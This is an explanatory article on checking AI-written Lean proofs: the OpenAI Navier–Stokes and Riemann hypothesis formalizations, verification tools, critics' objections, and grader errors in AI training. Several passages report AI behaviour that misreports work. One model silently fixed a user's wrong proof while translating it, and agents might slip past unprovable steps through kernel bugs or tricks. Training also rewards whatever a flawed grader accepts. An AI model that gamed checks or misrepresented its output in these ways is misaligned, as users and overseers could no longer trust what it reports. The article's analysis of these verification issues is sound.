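Bastounis and colleagues showed how an AI system can change an argument while translating it. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the user's proof was still wrong. In the same way, a paper with Lean code could contain a sign error that the model quietly corrected during translation.

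Their main example is the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI announced on September 8, a month before the large release. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", or develop a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blow-up and that Lean had checked the result. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalize and verify it. Because the formal proof was produced separately, it could differ from the original solution.

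Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They dispute only that the code is a translation of OpenAI's written proof, as opposed to another proof of the same theorem. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, y₁ and y₂, and averages 0. Write N for the operation that takes (√2 − 1) times the rate of change of F in the y₁ direction and adds the rate of change in the y₂ direction. The lemma reverses this operation to get a function N⁻¹F, and then limits how large the derivatives of N⁻¹F can be:

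- **Written proof:** the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m are at most a constant times the largest derivative of F up to order m + 4.
- **Lean code:** the same, but with derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

Both numbers come from splitting F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Reversing N divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so dividing by it makes that wave about 34 times larger. √2 is hard to approximate by fractions, and as a result this enlargement never exceeds a constant times the size of k, written |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies the wave by up to |k|ᵐ, again apart from a constant. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the wave was at most a constant divided by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ to begin with. Together these give

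|k|ᵐ × |k| / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

The number of pairs with size close to r is proportional to r, so adding up all the waves is like adding r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. That sum is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof instead estimates the waves by 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth.

The written estimate is therefore sound, given the bound on the enlargement, but Lean checked a weaker one. The weaker estimate was enough for the final theorem. The difference would matter to a mathematician who wanted to reuse Lemma 8.6 for a function with only m + 4 derivatives, because Lean has not checked that case.

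For a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code departs further from the paper. It uses a different method to prove a different inequality, which contains an extra quantity measuring how sharply the velocity varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. They had GPT-6 Astra look for discrepancies in both passages, which took about three minutes each, and then worked through the code themselves. The two examples show that mismatches exist in this proof, but not how common they are. Bastounis and colleagues also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, though they have examined it only briefly.

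How serious this is depends on what the Lean code is supposed to show. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorem but less so for Lemma 8.6. In its October announcement, OpenAI went further and promised formalizations of "many of the proofs". Lean users mostly care about the theorem. In September, before Bastounis and colleagues published, a reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) asked how certain the result was. Another reader, who had talked to better-informed people, replied that the more likely failure was that the problem had been coded wrongly into Lean, and presumed that people had checked for this by then. Buzzard's first test also compares only the two statements. None of this shows that the written proof is correct, so people still need to read it.

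### How much the impossibility theorem says about practice

To prove that no translator can be faithful in every case, Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial equation in n and several other unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but it only makes sense if N exists. N doesn't exist for the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

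Lean can still accept a translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, just as Rocq gives division by zero a conventional value. The code then takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1 without warning the user that the textbook's number does not exist.

The theorem is that no program can decide, for every such equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether N exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem could not do this. It could test whether the equation had a solution for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n that had none. But if every n had one, it would run forever without giving an answer. More complicated definitions of the same type are harder still, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

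The theorem gives very little information about how often translations go wrong. A person can't decide all these cases either, and few textbooks define a number this way. The argument also depends on a strict standard of faithfulness, under which the translator must refuse whenever N does not exist. Under a looser standard, the translator could write "if N is the smallest such n, then…", which keeps the textbook's reasoning and is easy to write without knowing whether N exists. The theorem doesn't explain the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 either, where anyone comparing the two versions can see that one has m + 4 and the other has m + 5.

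The made-up textbook is more useful as a warning about default values. A translator that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can use a default value to remove an awkward condition, and Lean will still accept the code.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The worst results on record come from a project at Meta. In the spring of 2026 its researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. For one book they reported formalizing 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked for a statement in that book without a fatal error, found none, and put the true figure at 0%. Another user, Brian Nugent, examined the part on algebraic geometry, where the researchers claimed about 60%, and found that the successes were exactly the results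 Mathlib already contained.

Lean had accepted all of this code, so readers could not tell from the number of accepted declarations whether the textbooks' theorems were among them. Meta's team had tried to test for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, but those systems evidently missed errors that people who knew Lean found quickly.

Later projects have done much better. Kakaes reports that experts found Anthropic's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem successful, unlike Meta's. Independent experts were also satisfied with four large formalizations that the startup Axiom Math announced in November. These judgments are good evidence of progress over a few months, but they are experts' opinions of selected projects and don't give an error rate.

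Buzzard's 38 out of 290 isn't an error rate for translation either, because it counts only code that stops short of the main theorem, which anyone can see by comparing the statement with the paper. It excludes the more dangerous failure, code that appears to state the main theorem but gets a definition or condition wrong. About 252 papers remain to be examined for this. If 5% of them had unfaithful statements, a random sample of 60 would include none of those less than one time in 20. A few people who know Lean could check that many, since Buzzard considers most such comparisons easy.

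### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think better statistics would not address the main problem. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticise it and reuse its ideas. In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution". They raise three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

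DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that a formal definition may not capture the idea behind it. Their example is Euler's 1750 formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when they write definitions, and then to produce flawless proofs of the wrong theorem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) adds that more software cannot fully solve this problem. A program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if someone first writes the question formally, and someone must then judge whether that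 formal version is right.

This judgement concerns a statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof. For the zeta function result, a reader has to understand nine lines and Mathlib's definitions instead of 199 pages. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends reviewing and testing specifications with particular care. A formal definition of a solid is also easier to test than Euler's informal one, because a user can try to prove in Lean that the hollow cube satisfies it.

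It is harder to confirm that a formal statement matches the claimed one when the statement needs many new definitions. Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement needs take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote. They cover the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning fails if a definition is too broad, because a list that accidentally admitted every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*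 (2026), which describes another large AI-assisted project, acknowledges that such formalizations are too large for any one person to check from end to end.

Lean has accepted proofs of the classification and Fermat's Last Theorem, both of which are clearly interesting. DeMillo and Lipton therefore go too far when they predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems.

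Their objection about regress is that a reader who trusts Lean also has to trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the people who wrote it. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can secretly insert a fault into a program whose source code looks clean. They also cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They think a hidden fault could spread through a shared library until a great deal of mathematics depended on it.

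The model's reasoning and its translation of the proof don't belong on that list. Nobody has to trust them, because the kernel rejects an invalid step wherever it came from. DeMillo and Lipton treat the papers that OpenAI withdrew as a sign that its verification is fragile, but those papers had no Lean code to verify. They also blame the independent checker nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean, but the two programs had different faults. Thompson's attack remains possible in principle, but it would have to affect several compilers in compatible ways, because people have written Lean checkers in many languages.

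DeMillo and Lipton are right that a fault in a shared library would spread. But people can recheck all of Mathlib within an hour whenever they improve a checker, and nobody can do that with the journals. They are also right to object to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's website, which no software can keep.

Their objection about utility would remain even if every definition and checker were perfect. They argue that a proof is valuable because people learn methods from it and use them elsewhere, whereas a proof that nobody can read provides only one bit of information, verified or not verified. They challenge AI companies to choose one important result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions.

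Knowing whether a statement is true can be useful even without an understandable proof. Bastounis and colleagues, who share much of this concern, agree that this applies to the Riemann hypothesis. Many theorems assume such a conjecture, and a proof removes the assumption. Four other papers in OpenAI's collection already cite its result on the zeta function. A reader of Computational Complexity drew a comparison with the Risch algorithm, a procedure for finding antiderivatives. It gives no insight into how anyone would arrive at the answer, but it meets the needs of people who just want to compute an integral.

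This answer is enough for people who want to use a theorem, but those who want to understand it learn from Lean only that there is something correct to understand. OpenAI has partly conceded this point by promising to improve the exposition in future papers and to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the major results.

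## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis: checking proofs too long to read

Readers of OpenAI's October papers could at least compare the Lean code with a written argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November came without a paper, so people could judge it only by running software on the code. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard had explained on Xena how to do this. He recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code:

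1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A person has to answer question 1. Software can answer most of the others, but people easily confuse questions 2 and 3. Suppose a submission defines "RiemannHypothesis" as the statement 1 = 1 and then proves it. The code would compile, and its last line would look exactly like that of a real proof.

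### How comparator works

For questions 3 and 4, Buzzard recommends comparator. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, Lean's developers built this tool to judge AI systems' proofs in a series of competitions. The person who wants to be convinced writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. The other side supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then does four things:

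1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data. Lean's own compiled files load straight into a program's memory, which gives an attacker an opening, so comparator avoids loading them.
2. It compares the two statements and every definition they depend on. For the Riemann hypothesis, these include the zeta function, the complex numbers and everything beneath them, so the "1 = 1" version would fail.
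3. It finds the axioms behind the proof. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a submission could otherwise just assume the theorem.
4. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user asks for them.

Comparator's result is reliable only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and at least one of the kernels is correct. The user also must not have compiled the submission on the same computer beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

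Comparator can also accept a useless answer if the challenge leaves a definition blank. For example, the blank might be for whether a conjecture is true or false. A submitter can fill it with the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. That proof is valid, so a person has to check the submitted answer.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13.4 million lines

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem.

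Question 1 was easy because Mathlib already contained the statement. Compiling the code was harder. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code can in theory delete a user's files, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there but took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The code is public, so anyone who distrusts a check run on a computer supplied by the company under examination can repeat it on another large enough machine.

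Buzzard then ran comparator, which confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Comparator would have rejected a theorem that left out any exponent. Every n of 3 or more is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime p. If n = pm, a solution for n gives a solution for p, because aⁿ = (aᵐ)ᵖ, so it is enough to prove the theorem for 4 and for the odd primes. Anthropic's main argument on its own works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof covers the "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, and the case of 4 goes back to Fermat.

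To look for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean, Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line that was not part of a definition or a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned and found that they only defined a tactic, a shorthand command for writing proofs. This was a sensible place to look, because the July exploits needed programs that sent unusual definitions straight to the kernel. The search was incomplete, however, because Lean also lets people put small programs inside proofs, and Buzzard relied on that agent to find the lines.

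He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed that version of Lean and found no soundness bugs. This is weak evidence, because a similar search in March found nothing in a kernel that probably already contained the Collatz fault. The code's 29,500 other theorems are stronger evidence, because anyone who could prove a contradiction in Lean could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines without them. The agents could still have used a trick to get past one last step they couldn't prove, but Buzzard thinks this extremely unlikely.

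An error in the checks of Fermat's Last Theorem would have done little harm, because people would have gone on believing something true. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was correct, and he says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalization. An error in checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have done more harm, because there was no accepted proof to fall back on.

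### The Riemann hypothesis in one day

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 17,374,215 lines in Levent Alpöge's code, spread over 175,187 files called modules. Two short modules contain the whole claim. They state five theorems and prove them by citing the other modules. One theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

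Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part of a complex number s is 1/2 if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros of the zeta function. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, so that the value Lean has to assign there doesn't affect the statement. A mathematician can compare these three lines with a textbook in a few minutes.

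Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of the checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By 22:05 UTC on November 20, the day of the release, these had passed:

| Check | Result | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing or broken files |
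| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical | A doctored library |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | Hidden assumptions and unfinished steps |
| Compare the statements, using con-leche | All five match | Altered definitions |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Invalid steps, unless the kernel has a bug |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads | Reliance on a bug found only in Lean's kernel |
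| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3¼ minutes on 64 threads | Programming errors in the checker's own method |
| Run lean4lean on every module | All accepted | Reliance on a bug in Lean's kernel that lean4lean did not copy |

The extra kernels mattered because Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, and its kernel may still have contained three more soundness bugs, for which Lean's developers announced fixes with version 4.34.0. The list of axioms also shows that the proof doesn't use `native_decide`, the command behind September's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

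Some entries in the log could alarm a reader who didn't know what they meant. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36 "declined" the proof because they don't support one of its data types. A checker that declines has stopped without a verdict, so the result counts neither for nor against the proof. A newer version of con-leche supports that data type and accepted the proof. The lean4lean that comes with Lean 4.36 couldn't read files from the older Lean. A suitable version stopped at its step limit on five modules, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

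The normal and hardened versions of Lean's single-threaded kernel were still checking the exported file. The hardened version stops when it detects corrupted memory. Comparator was also still running, although its comparison of the statements and its axiom check had passed.

### "Full confidence" and the unfinished runs

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their statement the next day, answering Buzzard's four questions and certifying that the theorem is stated correctly and its proof is correct. They added that volunteers had run the kernel checks on an "inert" export, a file of plain data that can't run malicious code hidden in the source. Two organisations that support the development of Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement.

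The statement came before the recommended tool had finished. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that on the morning of November 22 both forms of Lean's kernel were still checking the exported file. Comparator had not completed its kernel stage either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. The communities had nevertheless listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Perhaps another volunteer's run had finished sooner, or they were counting the replay of the compiled modules.

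This hardly weakens their conclusion, because the official kernel had accepted every module and the unfinished runs would mostly repeat that work on the same proof in another format. By then con-ron had also accepted the proof, and someone had rebuilt the code in a sandbox and obtained an identical export. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

Maier also mentions a result that makes the statement easier to trust. Volunteers combined the proof with an older formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ n ln(ln n) for every whole number n above 5,040, where e^γ is about 1.781. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. Someone who knows nothing about the zeta function can understand the inequality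 and test it on examples. The combined result had passed a full comparator run by November 22.

The unfinished runs mattered even less after November 25, when Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, made with colleagues and Claude. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this would have removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau and his colleagues rewrote the proof instead. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib can compile it in one or two hours. They also wrote a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

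In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that the compact edition passed every check on November 26. He ran comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, it had confirmed all five statements, and both forms of Lean's kernel had accepted the proof, as had nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein couldn't use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland ran the same check with it and got the same result.

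The short proof is partly independent evidence. If a step somewhere in the original's 17 million lines had passed only because of a bug in the checker, the rewriting could have removed that step or copied it. A copied step would now be somewhere in 76,000 lines, which a few experts could realistically search.

### What all the checks have in common

Running several kernels doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. The most serious shared flaw would be a contradiction in Lean's logic itself, because every correct kernel would then accept proofs of false statements. Breitner had con-leche built mainly because people kept finding programming errors in Lean's checkers, but its consistency proof also addresses the risk of a contradiction.

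In Breitner's account, the work began on July 30, when he asked Claude for a different kind of checker, one that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. If it simplified one expression to another, it would also prove that both stood for the same set. This was a certifying algorithm of the kind McConnell and colleagues describe. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead relies on a proof, completed in advance, that its method is safe for every input.

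That proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The statement False corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. Con-leche can therefore accept a contradiction only if set theory contains one, or if something outside its method, such as the compiler, fails.

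The set theory involved is stronger than the usual kind because it assumes that some very large infinite sets exist. The Riemann hypothesis can be restated as a claim about whole numbers, so Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin's result applies to it. If the kernels worked correctly, the hypothesis follows from this stronger theory. The checks don't show whether it also follows from the usual axioms, though few mathematicians would doubt the hypothesis for that reason.

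Nanoda and con-leche also read the same exported file, produced by a tool called lean4export. If the tool had dropped or garbled a step of the proof, the checkers would probably have rejected the file. A valid proof of the right statement is enough however it was produced, so the tool only has to export the statement and its definitions correctly. A mistake in those could go unnoticed, because comparator exports both the challenge and the solution with the same tool and might find the same wrong definition in each. Lean's kernel and lean4lean provide some protection, since they also checked the compiled modules directly.

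Faulty hardware is a much less likely explanation for so many acceptances. Sutherland worked at MIT and Rubinstein on servers in Waterloo, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export. Memory errors would have had to cause compatible failures on all these computers.

However, Claude had a part in almost everything. It wrote the proof with Alpöge and con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. Someone who suspected the model of deception would want evidence that doesn't depend on it. Such evidence is available, because Chris Bailey and Mario Carneiro started nanoda and lean4lean well before this proof existed, and Sutherland published the exported file with the commands for checking it. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run those commands without help from an AI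 system.

### A human proof released the same day

On November 20 Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to release it a year later, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

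The comparison is unfair to Masullo, whose draft came out early because of someone else's announcement. An AI model can also report a problem where there is none, and authors can often repair real gaps. But people check the two kinds of proof differently. Readers of a written proof can miss mistakes, so neither Conrad's months of reading nor an AI model that found nothing wrong could have certified every line. A kernel has to accept every step before it accepts the theorem. Sutherland had that result for 17 million lines in less time than Vakil's readers took to raise their first doubts about 940 pages, if he started soon after the release.

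If Masullo's draft is wrong, a reader can find out which idea fails and perhaps use the others. Masullo can also answer questions about the draft. The checks on Alpöge's code can't give it these advantages.

### Belief without understanding

Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of his own proof, and Maier adds that nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge drafted a written version with Claude but chose not to publish it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, compared with the 60,000 in Landymore's report.

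In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner, the evening before the release, whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure of that. He expected the proof to stand because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available. But Torres quotes his warning that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and reports that he expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years.

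The mathematician Terry Tao compared three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had "digested" them. One was a readable proof about the equations for frictionless fluids, and another was a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. He ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested because it existed only in Lean. Understanding a proof and checking it usually go together, but the Riemann proof soon had the most thorough check of the three, even though it was harder to learn from than the incomplete Navier–Stokes proof.

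Friedman, who called his own belief in Lean-verified results an appeal to authority, argues on Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians learn by doubting, and that a certificate can't replace this. Someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and will see why the claim is true when they fail. Lean can check every step for a reader, but this doesn't improve the reader's own picture of the subject. Friedman was writing about OpenAI's papers, a week before the Riemann proof, and his argument applies even more strongly to a proof with no paper.

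The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge's code was not a proof when he released it. The definition is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can rely on the checks to answer that question and still want an explanation.

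*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and the steps that lead from it to the theorem. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. If the estimate holds, the zeta function has no zero with real part above 1/2. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so none can have real part below 1/2 either, and all must have real part exactly 1/2. Readers isolated the steps from the estimate to the theorem and had two kernels check them, with the estimate as an assumption.

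The estimate is the difficult part, and it draws on much of modern number theory. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. For the zeta function, the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. The shorter Lean proof should make the work easier. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, not much longer than Masullo's draft.

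Alpöge released no written argument that could differ from the Lean code. As these written accounts appear, the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can occur in reverse, because a guide can misdescribe a step that Lean has checked. Lean's kernel can't detect that error, so people will have to compare the guide with the code.

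## Graders in AI training, and how checker errors combine with model errors

While an AI system is in training, a small program usually marks its answers, and no person looks at most of the marks. These graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes affect the model itself, because training makes it produce more of whatever the grader accepts.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from them. Each training run in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 questions, with eight answers per question on each of 12 passes, for a total of 480,000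 verdicts.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

A grader typically takes the last boxed expression in the model's text as the final answer, since models learn to box their answers. If there is no box, it takes whatever follows the words "answer is", or else the last line. The grader then tidies the expression, for example by deleting spaces, and compares it with the reference answer.

The comparison may have several stages. One grader that Xin (2026) tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* first checks whether the two answers are identical as text. If not, it tries to read both as numbers, and accepts them if they differ by at most 0.01%. If neither check finds a match, it uses SymPy. For example, if the reference answer is (x + 1)² and the model wrote x² + 2x + 1, the first two stages can't match them, but SymPy can simplify their difference to 0. At this stage the grader is subject to SymPy's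 bugs and to Richardson's limit on deciding whether a formula is always 0.

Other graders use an AI model to judge whether the answer matches the reference. A model can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" mean the same thing even if nobody has written a rule for it. But nobody can predict its mistakes by reading its code.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Four graders compared the rewritten answers with the originals, so every rejection was an error. The best grader accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. Xin scored each grader only on the forms it is claimed to handle, so the percentages come from slightly different tests. However, the two lowest scores came from different settings of the same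 program, Math-Verify, which disagreed with each other on 49.9% of cases. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

The SymPy-based grader never rejected a rewrite that it could read. It gave no verdict on the other 12.7%, which included every set and every unreduced fraction. A training program that counts a missing verdict as a fail would falsely reject all of these.

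Models don't write such variants equally often, so these figures are not error rates for real answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured those rates. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge 8,000 answers, and confirmed on a sample that people agreed with it. They then ran three popular rule-based graders on one strong model's answers. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder collections of questions. The graders also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to compare.

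Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. Two AI models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct, and the researchers found one mistake when they checked 200 of these by hand. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. To estimate how often the grader rejects a correct answer, we also need to count the correct answers it accepted. The team had generated about a million answers, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If the grader correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000 or so, it rejected about 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or 10%, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

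A false-rejection rate of that size can still waste a lot of training. Early in the runs by Xu and colleagues, the grader rejected every answer to about 50% of the questions, while AI judges rejected every answer to only 35%. The model could therefore have learned from another 15% of the questions, which were the hard ones.

Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small AI model that rechecks answers that the rule-based grader rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) put the improvement at 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, with each training step taking 6% longer. They also note that TinyV's false-acceptance rate is unreported. That is a serious omission, because rechecking rejected answers can only add acceptances, and some of those will be false.

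### Wrong answers marked right

Rule-based graders accept few wrong answers, but Xin found one kind of false acceptance that is perfectly predictable. The SymPy-based grader tolerates a difference of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,001 and 10,000. Xin changed reference answers by 1 and submitted them. The grader accepted 16% of these wrong answers overall, but it rejected every one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. SymPy did not cause this error, because the grader accepts such answers before calling SymPy.

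AI graders tend to accept more wrong answers than rule-based graders do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the AI model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But in another test, an AI grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

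### What an acceptance is worth

The probability that an accepted proof is valid depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 candidate proofs and 1% of them are valid. The checker accepts 95% of valid proofs and 0.1% of invalid ones. It then accepts 950 of the 1,000 valid proofs and 99 of the 99,000 invalid ones, so an accepted proof is valid with probability 950/1,049, or about 0.91.

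This is an example of Bayes' rule. If v is the share of candidates that are valid, a is the false-acceptance rate and b is the false-rejection rate, then

P(valid, given acceptance) = v(1 − b) / (v(1 − b) + (1 − v)a).

Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

| Candidates that are valid | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
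| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.49 |

A checker that rejects half of all valid proofs is annoying, but it only slightly lowers the share of accepted proofs that are valid. That share falls much more if the model is right a tenth as often, even with the same checker. A grader's record with one model may therefore not carry over to another. Suppose a grader's acceptances are right 99% of the time for a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. If the grader's error rates stay the same, its acceptances will be right only 30% of the time for a model that answers 1% correctly. Success rates on difficult open problems are closer to 1% than to 70%.

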